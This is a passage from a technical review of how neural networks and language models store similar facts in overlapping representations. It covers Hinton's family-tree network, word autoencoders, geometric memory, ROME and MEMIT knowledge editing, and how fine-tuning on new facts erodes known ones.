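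The network could therefore store a category and a few familiar members of it in the same weights. It could learn what set Rover apart because it saw Rover repeatedly, but it could not do the same for dogs it saw only once. Similarly, a language model may learn what a certain kind of person is usually like, but little else about one who rarely appears in its training text. However, the simulations used only 24 units, and McClelland and Rumelhart chose the patterns themselves, including how similar they were.

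### Learning which similarities matter

A network that learns its own patterns can discover similarities it was never given. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) describes a network trained on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. The trees had the same shape, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. The network received a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", and had to name everyone who fitted. Each person had a separate input unit, so every pair of people was equally similar at the start.

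The trees contain 104 facts of this kind. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them and tested it on the other four, then repeated the process from a different random start. The network answered all four correctly in one run and three in the other. Simply counting which answers appeared with each person in training would have done badly, because the person in each test question had appeared with other answers but never with the right one.

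The network had to represent each person with six units. One unit came to encode the person's nationality, another their generation, and a third their branch of the family. The training facts never mentioned generations or branches, but these properties make relationships easy to predict. No unit encoded the person's sex, probably because each relationship word already determines the sex of the answer.

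Most of the six units ignored nationality, so each English person had nearly the same representation as their Italian counterpart. This similarity let the network use what it learned about one family to fill gaps in the other. It also made the network slightly activate the right answer's counterpart in the wrong family in all four test cases Hinton displayed. This was the beginning of a conflation, though the activation was too weak to change most answers.

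The original experiment used only four test questions, and Paccanaro and Hinton later reported, in *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, a method that generalised better on family relationships than any previously published one. Even so, the original experiment shows that training can produce useful overlap, and that the kind of overlap that is useful depends on the questions the network has to answer. If the task had only been to identify who was English, nothing in it would have pushed the network to represent Colin like an Italian.

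### When words support one another

Earlier work on toy models of superposition mostly treated interference as noise for ReLU to remove. Prieto and colleagues studied when a trained network uses interference instead, in the experiment that gave "December" and "Christmas" overlapping directions. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after discarding prepositions and other very common words. For each block of 20 lines or paragraphs, they recorded which of these words appeared. This produced about 1.6 million training samples, each a list of 10,000 zeros and ones. As in the toy model, an autoencoder was trained to compress each list into m numbers and reconstruct it from them.

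Let xᵢ be 1 if word i is present and 0 if not, and let Iᵢ be the interference term in the toy model's readout formula. If the words appear independently, Iᵢ contains no information about xᵢ and can only make xᵢ harder to recover. But real words are correlated, so Iᵢ can provide much of the information needed to infer xᵢ.

This is easiest to see without ReLU. The best linear network makes WᵀW equal to a matrix P that projects each sample onto the first m principal components of the data. Suppose the data have low rank, meaning that they vary in no more than m directions. The network then reproduces every sample exactly, so the signal and the interference have to add up to the true value. With values measured from their averages, this gives

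Pᵢᵢ xᵢ + Iᵢ = xᵢ, and so Iᵢ = (1 − Pᵢᵢ) xᵢ.

The interference is proportional to the true value and supplies exactly the part that the signal lacks. For example, if two words always appear together, a network with one dimension can give each a direction of 1/√2. Half of each word's readout then comes from the word itself and half from the other word. The same collapse into a shared component causes merging, but here it causes no error because neither word appears without the other.

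Data from real text are only approximately low-rank, so the interference equals (1 − Pᵢᵢ)xᵢ minus an error from the variation that the m components miss. A network with ReLU can use both overlap, to represent what words share, and a negative bias, to suppress some of the errors.

### Why a network would choose to share

Sharing also works with smaller weights. The network needs a direction of length about 1 for each word to store n words separately and filter out the interference, so the squared weights add up to about n. Projecting onto m components needs a total of m. For 10,000 words and 1,000 components, the total is a tenth as large. Weight decay penalises this total, so it favours sharing, especially when m is much smaller than n.

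Prieto and colleagues tested the argument on 12 artificial features with circular correlations, like those of the months, where each month appears most often with its neighbours. A linear network always arranged the features according to the main components of the data. With fewer than six dimensions, a network with ReLU produced the same circle. Between six and ten dimensions, it arranged the features in opposite pairs, as in the earlier toy models, perhaps because six dimensions are just enough for 12 features in such pairs. With 12 dimensions, every feature had its own direction and the circle disappeared.

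The networks trained on Wikipedia behaved similarly. With 200 dimensions, words formed clear clusters by meaning, such as sports or personal names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. The researchers judged the clusters from two-dimensional maps of the word vectors, which can distort distances. A small transformer trained to report which words had appeared so far in a text also formed clusters and arranged the months in a circle.

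Overlap helped the network reproduce "Beatles", a moderately rare word. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network barely reproduced it. In real passages, it recovered more than half of the variation in whether the word was present, because related words such as the band members' surnames added to the readout. Context improved the result in 81 per cent of the validation samples that contained the word. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", ReLU and the negative bias kept the network from outputting it.

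The drawback of this bias is that the network does poorly when a word appears in an unusual context. On its own, "Christmas" reached only 0.2 against a target of 1, and it needed words such as "December" to get closer. A comparable memory for facts would do well on a rarely mentioned poet whose attributes are typical of her group and badly on one whose attributes are not.

In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. The remaining words, more than half the vocabulary, presumably fell below the accuracy threshold. But even words that the networks reproduced badly formed sensible clusters. In the smallest network, the science words separated into medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. A network can therefore represent what kind of thing a word refers to even when it can't reliably identify the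 word.

None of these networks stores facts about people, and their task differs from answering a question because an autoencoder's input includes the word it has to reproduce. Related words help confirm that "Christmas" is present, but training penalises the network for adding "Christmas" to a passage that merely mentions December. A model asked about an attribute that was missing from its training data has to supply something that related facts only suggest, which is what that penalty discourages. The experiments show that networks learn overlaps that reflect correlations in text, but they are only indirect evidence that language models use such overlaps to fill in missing facts.

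No passage mentions both Daems and Roelants, so the parallel is more likely to be between attributes. Descriptions of many people include both "Flemish" and "wrote in Dutch", so a model that has learned only that Daems was Flemish could be somewhat more likely to predict that Daems wrote in Dutch.

### Position on a map or a circle

Networks can also develop meaningful shapes when their inputs are uncorrelated. To explain this, Prieto and colleagues distinguish between presence-coding and value-coding features. A presence-coding feature indicates whether something, such as the word "December", is there. A value-coding feature holds a number, such as a city's longitude, that a later layer can read along some direction.

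Researchers trained a small network to give the compass direction from one American city to another, with eight possible answers. The cities came from the 1,000 most populous, and no pair appeared more than once. The network nevertheless arranged the cities into a map. A linear readout fitted to some of them predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Keeping only the directions in the network's internal representation that held coordinates reduced its accuracy from 98 to 93 per cent, while removing them reduced it to 22 per cent.

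A network with such a map can answer questions about pairs it never saw by comparing their coordinates. This differs from inference that relies on interference between similar facts. Seattle and Portland have similar vectors because their positions are similar, and the network uses that similarity to answer. A cluster or circle in a language model's activations therefore doesn't establish constructive interference by itself. One test is whether its arrangement matches how often the items occur together, as it does for the months in Wikipedia text.

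### Recall as a sum of weak evidence

In at least one real language model, factual answers appear to come from adding up partial evidence. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied how Pythia 2.8B completes statements such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They measured how much each part of the model directly raised the score of each possible answer. For attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, they also measured how much of this effect came from the subject's tokens and how much from the relation's.

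They found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads read mainly from the subject and raise the scores of its attributes, such as Italy and Rome for the Colosseum.
- Relation heads read mainly from the relation and raise many answers of the right type, such as Italy and Spain.
- Mixed heads do both.
- Feed-forward layers at the end of the prompt raise many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

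Suppose the subject adds 2 to both Italy and Rome, and the relation adds 2 to both Italy and Spain. Neither source alone determines the answer, but together they give Italy 4 and Rome and Spain 2 each. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. A network could add 1 if the number is even, add 1 if it is divisible by 3, and then subtract 1.5. The result is positive only if both conditions hold.

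They also describe the contributions as interfering constructively, but in a slightly different sense. In a matrix memory, another stored fact helps because its key overlaps with the one in use. In Pythia, several parts of the model each contribute evidence about the question itself. Overlap between similar subjects could affect the evidence from the subject, but this experiment didn't measure that.

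The additive method explains some plausible wrong answers. Subject heads can supply an attribute the question didn't ask for. One subject head still raised "basketball" substantially when the prompt asked which country Michael Jordan was from. Relation heads have the opposite weakness, because they favoured much the same cities whatever the subject was. For a well-known subject, the evidence from the name can outweigh that preference. For Daems it might not, in which case the model would tend to give a town it favours for birthplace questions in general. This would help if she came from such a town but hurt otherwise.

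Chughtai and colleagues wrote a small set of prompts by hand and kept only those for which the right answer was among the model's top ten. Their results therefore describe successful or nearly successful recall, and the account of Daems is an extrapolation from them. They also looked briefly at other models and found similar mechanisms, but early results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

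### Links stored as distances

The inferences so far have filled in one missing attribute, but a memory in which related items sit close together can sometimes also answer a question that requires several steps. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a star-shaped graph, in which many separate paths of equal length run outwards from a central node. Transformers were trained on every link between neighbouring nodes, in both directions. They were also trained to give the first step from the centre towards the endpoints of 75 per cent of the paths, then tested on the remaining endpoints.

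If the model stored the links as a lookup table, it would have to trace the path back from the endpoint one link at a time, up to ten times, before producing its first token. This should be very hard to learn by gradient descent, because training provides no guidance on the intermediate steps and a partly correct sequence of steps is not rewarded. Yet the models did well on unseen paths in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, with accuracy as high as 100 per cent. Mamba, a type of network without attention, also succeeded.

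The models succeeded because training had moved the vectors of nodes on the same path closer together than those of nodes on different paths. They could then solve the task in one step by choosing the neighbour of the centre whose vector best matched the endpoint's. When the researchers froze the node vectors at their random starting values, the models failed.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this geometric memory, in contrast to associative memory. The simplest associative memory gives each node u an arbitrary vector Φ(u), stores the links in a matrix W, and scores a link between u and v as Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v). The simplest geometric memory scores the link as Φ(u)·Φ(v), without W, so the links are stored in how the vectors are arranged.

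A small example suggests where the extra information comes from. Two chains, a–b–c and d–e–f, can be written as a table with 1 for each linked pair and 0 for every other pair. Keeping only the strongest component for each chain, much as an autoencoder keeps its main components, lowers the score for a and b from 1 to 0.5. It also raises the score for a and c, which have no direct link, from 0 to 0.35, while the score for a and d stays at 0. The compressed table is less precise about direct links, but it shows which nodes belong to the same chain.

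This works because the strongest components of a table of links also dominate the table of connections several steps long. But a score of 0.35 that helps show a and c are connected can mislead someone who wants to know whether they are neighbours. Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore describe retrieval from a geometric memory as approximate and warn that it may produce false associations.

The graph has only one kind of link, but facts about people have many. Daems taught in Kortrijk and Roelants was born there, so a memory that placed linked items close together could bring all three near one another. That would help a model answer which poets had a connection to Kortrijk. But if closeness didn't also preserve the kind of link, the model would be more likely to wrongly answer "Kortrijk" when asked where Daems was born.

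The models developed this geometry even when they trained only on individual links, without any path-finding. Noroozizadeh and colleagues reject simple versions of several possible explanations. On small graphs, the same networks could fit the links as a lookup table when their node vectors were frozen, so they had enough capacity for one. Gradient descent found a lookup table in as few as two steps, while the geometry took about 100. For graphs with few links per node, the geometry wasn't much more compact than a lookup table. The geometry also appeared without weight decay.

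This complicates the explanation from the word experiments, in which small networks and weight decay encouraged sharing. Those pressures may strengthen sharing without being necessary for it. In a two-layer model with more dimensions than nodes and no weight decay, the standard training loss still led to vectors that used only a few main components of the graph. Noroozizadeh and colleagues partly explain why, but leave open how the two kinds of memory compete in deeper networks. The transformers' geometry was also less orderly than the two-layer model's, perhaps because transformers mix both kinds of memory.

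The evidence comes from artificial graphs, mostly of one shape, and from small to mid-sized models. For large graphs, training on the links in both directions was critical, but ordinary text often states a fact in only one direction. Studies of multi-step questions in natural language, such as "What is the calling code of Frida Kahlo's birthplace?", have had mixed results. Language models may store some facts geometrically, but these experiments don't establish how many.

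### Two stores for two jobs

The amount of overlap that is best for inference is bad for telling individuals apart. In the ape example, suppose the memory has learned that three apes like onions but has learned nothing about a fourth. The fourth inherits a score of 0.92 if the overlap is 0.8, but only 0.25 if the overlap is 0.1. However, the memory learns the differences between the apes more than four times as fast at the lower overlap, at a rate of 0.9 instead of 0.2.

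McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, in *Why there are complementary learning systems in the hippocampus and neocortex* (1995), argued that the brain handles this conflict with two systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly. Few of its neurons are active at once, and each responds to a specific combination of circumstances, so the patterns for even similar events can have little overlap. The neocortex changes slowly and uses overlapping patterns, which let it find what many experiences have in common. Each time the hippocampus reactivates a recent memory, the neocortex adjusts slightly, and after many repetitions it can support the memory on its own. This would explain why damage to the hippocampal system disrupts recent memories but leaves remote ones intact.

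A language model's weights have no such division built in, so they have to support both inference and exact recall. Some layers of Pythia 2.8B partly separate athletes with shared names, which suggests that different layers might still specialise to some extent.

The theory also explains why the overlapping store has to learn slowly. McClelland and colleagues point out that networks learn what items have in common if they are trained on each one gradually, interleaved with the others. Changing the weights rapidly for one item would also alter the responses to all similar items. Pretraining on a large mixture of text roughly meets the condition of gradual, interleaved learning, but teaching a finished model a single new fact does not.

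## What happens to similar facts when one is changed or added

Most of the evidence so far comes from inspecting trained networks or training new ones. Changing one fact in a trained model and seeing which others change is a more direct test of shared storage. If two facts share weights, changing one should disturb the other, and the disturbance should grow with the overlap between their keys. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen described an extreme case, catastrophic interference, in which small networks that had learned one set of addition facts lost them while learning another.

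Researchers can edit a fact by calculating a change to particular weights, or add facts by training the model further. Both methods disturb similar facts, though not always for the same reason as in the associative memory.

### How an edit reaches other facts

Meng and colleagues, who traced where GPT-2 XL looks up facts, also developed ROME, a method for editing them. ROME treats one matrix in a feed-forward layer as an associative memory and changes the value that a single key retrieves. The new matrix Ŵ must return the new value v* for the edited key kₑ. Among the matrices that do this, ROME selects the one with the smallest total squared error on the other stored key-value pairs, measured over keys from a large sample of text.

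Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived what this does to other facts. Let the columns of a matrix K be the other keys, and let C = KKᵀ. If the old matrix W already fitted those pairs as well as possible, the best change has the form

Ŵ − W = Λ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ.

The edit succeeds only if Ŵkₑ = v*, so the vector Λ must equal (v* − Wkₑ)/(kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ). Multiplying the change by another fact's key, kⱼ, shows how far that fact's readout moves:

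(Ŵ − W)kⱼ = p(kₑ, kⱼ) (v* − Wkₑ), where p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ.

The other fact therefore receives a fraction p of the shift intended for the first, from none of it at p = 0 to all of it at p = 1.

The coefficient p is the overlap between two keys after whitening. The matrix C records how much keys vary in each direction, and whitening multiplies every key by C^(−1/2) so that they vary equally in all directions. Suppose two keys overlap by 0.8 because they share one direction, and each also has a direction of its own. If keys in general vary equally along all three directions, p is 0.8. If their variance along the shared direction is 20 times as large, p falls to 0.17. Whitening therefore gives less weight to features that many subjects share.

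This discount may do little to reduce interference between facts about two obscure poets. Few passages mention minor Flemish poets, so keys vary little along any direction that encodes being one, and whitening would leave most of the overlap along that direction in place. The formula also divides by the squared length of the edited key after whitening, which is larger for keys that point in unusual directions. Editing a typical subject should therefore disturb an unusual one more than the reverse.

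With many edits, the shifts add up. Hu and colleagues describe the total shift as growing in proportion to the number of edits. This is right if the shifts point the same way, but shifts in unrelated directions partly cancel, so their total grows more like the square root of the number of edits. When Hu and colleagues repeatedly used ROME to edit GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, its confidence in unrelated facts fell steadily until it could no longer produce them.

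### How much of the overlap is in the name

Hu and colleagues measured p for every pairing of 128 facts in 11 models, from the smallest GPT-2 to a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights. Every model could complete all 128 facts correctly, so the sample provides little evidence about rare ones. In every layer of every model, most values of p were close to zero and a few were large. The angles between keys in two Llama 3 models clustered around 90 degrees after whitening but not before.

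Overlap was weaker in larger models, as measured by kurtosis, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are extreme. Higher kurtosis therefore doesn't mean that the most similar pairs interfere less. In the smallest GPT-2, the 20 highest values of p ranged from 1.00 down to 0.61. In GPT-J, 14 values were 1.00 and the next was 0.13. The larger model had separated the moderately similar subjects but treated seven pairs as identical in its first layer.

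One of these pairs was the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, both native speakers of Russian. In the first layer of three GPT-2 models, p was between 0.87 and 0.98, depending on the model and on which man's fact was the edit target. In GPT-J it was 1.00 in both directions. Hu and colleagues conclude that if an editor used this layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French, the model would also give French as Bukovsky's.

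The two men share a nationality, but their names also end in the same characters. So do the names in the other six pairs at 1.00, including Pierre Trabaud and Patrick Rambaud, and Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1, which come from rival companies. The next pair down in GPT-J was Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000, a sports car. Hu and colleagues took each key from the last token of the name. In GPT-2, one round of attention adds information from the rest of the name before the first feed-forward layer. GPT-J runs the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in parallel, so its first feed-forward layer receives only the last token. Two names that end in the same token therefore have the same key there, regardless of what the model has learned about the people or things they refer to.

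I would not dismiss the pair on those grounds, since a surname ending in "-ovsky" is real evidence that someone speaks Russian, and a model could reasonably use it. But the pair is much better evidence that the first layer confuses similar spellings than that the model stores facts about people with similar lives together. Meng and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts mostly in its middle layers. A more informative test would measure p in those layers for Daems and Roelants, whose names are not similar, and for Lieve Daems and the cyclist Jef Daems.

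### When an edit breaks a pattern

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied facts that belong to a larger pattern. They arranged 2,048 invented entities in a circle, in three random orders, and trained a two-layer transformer on facts such as which entity sits two places clockwise of another. The network's internal vectors formed a ring in the same order. It recalled 94 to 99 per cent of the facts in each order and worked out many others missing from the training text.

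Using ROME to move an answer one place round the circle lowered accuracy on other facts by about 2 percentage points. Moving it two places lowered accuracy by about 67 points, and three places by about 76. Accuracy fell about as much on the orders that an edit didn't involve as on the one it did. Even edits that corrected the network's mistakes lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average. The more an edit distorted the distances between entities, the lower the accuracy, and distortion accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in accuracy between edited models. Nishi and colleagues call this distortion representation shattering.

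Their results bear on the shift v* − Wkₑ, which Hu and colleagues' formula multiplies by p to give the damage. Choosing a more distant answer makes the shift larger but doesn't change the subject's key, so p stays the same. An edit to a fact with close neighbours could therefore be fairly harmless if the new answer resembles the old one.

A two-layer network can lose most of its knowledge after a small edit, but large models are more robust. Nishi and colleagues made 36 false edits to the order of the months in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. As the edits moved the answers further from the correct ones, the ring that the months form in the model's activations became more distorted, and the model's score on a general reasoning test declined gradually. They consider this compelling evidence, though not proof, that the distortion causes the decline. An edit changes the ring and the answers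 at once, so the distortion could also be a by-product.

### What later work on editing found

Whether similarity makes edits fail depends on how close the keys are. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can edit thousands of facts together. Mixing facts made no tangible difference to its success, whether their subjects and answers were of similar or different types. But two subjects can both be people without having similar keys. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) gave every fact in a batch the same subject, leaving everything else unchanged. MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply with only two facts and fell below 50 per cent with ten, whereas batch size hardly affected it when the subjects were different. The theory would predict this, because a linear memory can't return several different values for one key.

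Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Representation Editing*, used the editing method MEMIT to change 100 facts at a time in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. It succeeded on 86 per cent of assorted facts, but on only 71 per cent of French sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y", 64 per cent of Chinese ones and 56 per cent of a mixture of the two. Similarity may not explain the whole gap, because the assorted facts and the capitals came from different sources, and capitals are among the best-known facts, which may make them harder to change. The researchers then estimated the directions that similar sentences share and removed them from each edit. In batches of 2,000 edits, this raised success on one benchmark from 87 to 94 per cent, while accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 32 to 30 per cent. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) also found that edits often spread too far and created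 contradictions in related branches of knowledge.

I think Hu and colleagues go too far in calling superposition the fundamental reason that models break down after many edits. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, found that ROME-style methods overfit the edited facts and make the edited matrix grow out of proportion. After controlling both problems, they made 10,000 edits in sequence without lowering the model's performance on other tasks. The keys presumably still overlapped, so overlap alone doesn't make a model break down. However, a model can maintain its general performance while getting a few similar facts wrong, so this result doesn't show that the facts most similar to each edited one were unaffected.

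Other remedies reduce the overlap itself. *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes AlphaEdit, which restricts each change to a null space, the set of directions in which the change has no effect on a chosen set of stored keys. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) traces part of the interference between unrelated edits to an average direction that they all share, and removes that part by subtracting the average. Kropff and Treves fixed their model of memory in much the same way.

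An edit can change a model's answer without erasing the original fact. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that ROME and MEMIT rely on the same positions in the weights for very different facts. A sparse mask trained on a small set of edits could recover the original answers for edits it had not seen.

Storing each fact separately does not solve the problem either if the model still has to find it by similarity. Some editing methods keep new facts in a list outside the model and retrieve the closest match. *MedREK* (2025) reports that one such method often returned the wrong medical entry because entries with similar wording had overlapping keys. Those entries shared no weights, so the confusion must have come from the lookup.

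Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, edited a type of model that keeps a learned vector for each short sequence of tokens and looks it up whenever that sequence occurs, so they could see exactly which facts shared storage. Sharing a vector helps an edit work for new wordings, but it also spreads the edit to facts that should have stayed the same. When they changed only the vectors for two-token sequences, 96 per cent of edits also worked for rephrased questions, and accuracy on unrelated facts was 84.5 per cent. With four-token sequences, which fewer sentences share, the figures were 58 and 87.4 per cent. When they changed vectors for single tokens as well as for sequences of two, three and four, accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 85.2 to 74.6 per cent. Two edits can also need conflicting changes to the same vector, so making one succeed may cause the other to fail.

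### Teaching a model new places

Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, can make the model worse at questions it used to answer correctly. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 facts it already recalled reliably and 8,000 it never got right. They then tested it on other facts it had recalled reliably before this training. Accuracy on these rose to 93 per cent while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When they left the new facts out, accuracy stayed at about 96 per cent. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, scored 11 to 12 points lower with the new facts included than when trained on known facts alone.

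Researchers tested which new facts lower a model's accuracy on facts it already knows by inventing places and teaching the model which country each was in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Learning a million places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places it had known by 39 points, while learning places with random identifiers lowered it by only 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million.

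Kaplan and colleagues then made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with tokens from random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's vectors for each set were to its vectors for real cities. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 facts from each set.

| Invented places | Average cosine with real cities | Accuracy lost on known places |
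|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like places | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The loss rose with the overlap at every step, and the overlap existed before the model learned any of the new facts. The answers affected the loss far less than the overlap did. In a test with a million facts, Kaplan and colleagues replaced the countries with invented country names or random labels. Name-like places still caused a loss of 38 to 41 points, while random identifiers caused a loss of about 4.

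This is the closest match to the theory among the experiments on real models, but it has the same weakness as the case of Mayakovsky and Bukovsky. Replacing tokens makes a name both less like a city and less like any particular city's name. A separate classifier did rate the name-like places as more city-like, so spelling may not fully explain the result. But the experiment can't separate the two effects, and it doesn't show what would happen to a pair like Daems and Roelants, whose names have nothing in common. The invented names also had random countries. If a model had learned to guess a country from the sound of a name, its guesses would be wrong a million times in training, and it might lose facts about real places that depended on such guesses.

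### Why overlap would predict the loss

Kaplan and colleagues explain their results with the same associative memory as before. When the model trains on a new fact with key k_new and answer a, one small step of gradient descent changes the matrix by

ΔW = η (u_a − ū) k_newᵀ.

Here η is the learning rate, u_a is the vector of the correct answer, and ū is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the probability that the model currently gives each one. For an old fact with key k_old, the score of any answer y then changes by

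η · u_y·(u_a − ū) · (k_new·k_old).

The answer term determines which answers' scores rise or fall, and by how much. The key overlap determines how much of that change applies to each old fact. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises Greece's score for Milan, because Bergadena and Milan have similar keys. Learning that Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece produces an equally large change toward Greece, but little of it applies to Milan because their keys overlap less.

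An old fact survives if its margin is large enough. The margin is the lead of the right answer over its closest competitor before fine-tuning. When the model learns M new facts with assorted answers, most of the pushes cancel, and what remains is a random disturbance. The probability of forgetting the old fact is then roughly a decreasing function of

m / (η√(S/d)),

where m is the margin, d is the width and S is M times the average squared overlap between the new keys and the old one. By this formula, halving a fact's margin is as harmful as doubling the overlap or quadrupling the number of new facts. A rare fact with a weak signal would have a small margin, so it should be among the first to go.

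With the measured cosines, the formula ranks the damage correctly within each experiment but not between experiments. A million random identifiers with an average cosine of 0.45 give an S of at least 200,000. Ten thousand name-like places give at most 10,000, because no squared cosine exceeds 1. The identifiers should therefore have done more damage, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. This may be because all the model's vectors share a large component, so a cosine of 0.45 indicates almost no meaningful overlap. Whitening the keys, as in Hu and colleagues' coefficient, would reduce the effect of such a component.

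Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative. Their proof assumes that the new facts all have different answers, none of them the old fact's answer, but their experiments reused the same countries. It also assumes that keys stay fixed during fine-tuning, but they found that keys move. They compared each known place's vector in a middle layer before and after training. The vector drifted by about 5 per cent (one minus the cosine) while the model learned the question format. When the new facts used random identifiers, the drift stopped there, but with name-like places it reached about 11 per cent. The known and invented places also moved apart, so the model wasn't merging them. Some of the forgetting may therefore happen because the old keys moved away from what the memory stored for them, as well as because new values leaked in.

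### Three explanations for the loss

Kaplan and colleagues compare interference with two other explanations. The first, a behavioural one, is that fine-tuning on unknown facts might teach a model to answer whether or not it has any basis for doing so. If so, random identifiers should do as much harm as names, since both require the model to give answers it had no grounds for, but they do less. This rules out a general habit of guessing, though the model could still have learned to guess only about things that look like place names.

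The other explanation is that the weights are full, so new facts displace old ones. Random identifiers count against this too, since the model stored a million of them with little loss of old facts. The sizes involved make it even less likely. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes roughly eight bits, so the answers to a million questions take about 8 million bits. At the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, this model could hold about 3 billion bits. Storing the names as well would take more, but even a model with no free space shouldn't need to lose two-fifths of its known places to make room.

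Interference is therefore the best of the three explanations for this loss, provided that it includes interference between similar spellings. Capacity can still matter, though. If pretraining gave a fact little capacity, a similar fact learned later may overwrite it more easily.

### Facts the model knew less well

The main experiments tested only facts that the model got right under every one of several differently worded prompts. Facts like Daems's birthplace would rarely qualify. In an appendix, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the first experiment with facts that the model got right under some prompts but not others. Accuracy on these fell by about 21 points, from 64 to 43 per cent, compared with about 13 points for the well-known facts. In the two larger models, accuracy fell by 18 to 19 points on the less consistently answered facts and by 11 to 12 on the well-known ones.

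This agrees with the predicted role of the margin, though less strongly than the figures suggest, because accuracy on the partly known facts settled at about 60 per cent even without new facts. Adding new facts lowered accuracy on the partly known facts by 17 points from that level, and on the well-known facts by 15 points. The difference is clearer as a share of the facts the model could otherwise have answered: it lost 28 per cent of the partly known facts and 16 per cent of the well-known ones.

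The pattern reversed for the facts that the model knew least, those for which its top answer was never correct under any of the prompts. After training that included new facts, it got about 14 per cent of these right, close to its score before training. After training on well-known facts alone, it got only 4 or 5 per cent. So the group that most resembles rare knowledge suffered more from training on well-known facts alone than from training that included new ones. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easy facts strengthens a way of answering that doesn't suit facts the model barely knows. But they sorted facts by how reliably the model answered them, not by how often the training text mentioned them, so they didn't test the effect of rarity itself.

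### Learning new facts without losing old ones

If forgetting comes from interference, it should be possible to prevent it without preventing learning. Kaplan and colleagues tried this with self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, froze a copy of it, and continued training on the full mixture, with a penalty in the loss whenever the model's next-token probabilities moved away from the frozen copy's. Accuracy on the known facts fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, and accuracy on the new facts ended up less than 1.5 points lower.

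Constraining the weights helped much less than self-distillation. Keeping them close to an earlier version, or training only a small set of extra weights, left accuracy on known facts at 80 to 83 per cent, compared with 78 for ordinary fine-tuning and 91 for self-distillation. The memory formula suggests that this is because a limit on the size of weight changes restricts them all alike, whether or not they overlap with an old key, whereas the interference appears directly in the outputs.

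Self-distillation also apparently needs to preserve only a small part of the output, the ranking among plausible answers. In the experiment with 10,000 name-like places, Kaplan and colleagues applied the penalty only to the 76 tokens with the highest probability in the frozen copy. Forgetting fell from about 10 points to 3, as it did with the full penalty, and the drift in the vectors for known places stopped at about 5 per cent, the same as with random identifiers. When they applied the penalty to 76 random tokens instead, forgetting stayed at about 10 points.

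Another option is to update only the attention layers. The 1.5-billion-weight model then kept 93 per cent accuracy on known facts but learned only 1 per cent of the new ones, so this method suits only cases where the model isn't meant to learn new facts. Self-distillation and attention-only training also worked on ordinary instruction data, in which facts appear only in passing. Standard fine-tuning ended 7.4 points below the best accuracy in any run, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation and 0.9 for attention-only training.

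### Answers that spread from a single text

Training on a new text can also change a model's answers about unrelated subjects. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, each built around one of 12 words for a colour, place, job or food. One text claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this priming, and measure it by how many times more likely the word becomes after other prompts on the same theme. The effect also appeared after prompts on a different theme, but it was much weaker.

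The prompts about joy and sand both ask for a colour, so they share a relation even though their subjects are hardly similar. If a key represents a subject and a relation together, the keys for two questions about colour overlap even when their subjects don't, and the memory picture would predict this kind of leak.

Sun and colleagues could predict the amount of priming from the probability the model assigned to the word before training. Words with a probability below about one in a thousand caused priming, and more probable words caused very little. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Three exposures to a text, 20 training steps apart, were enough to produce the pattern. The relationship was much weaker when the text appeared in the prompt instead of the training data.

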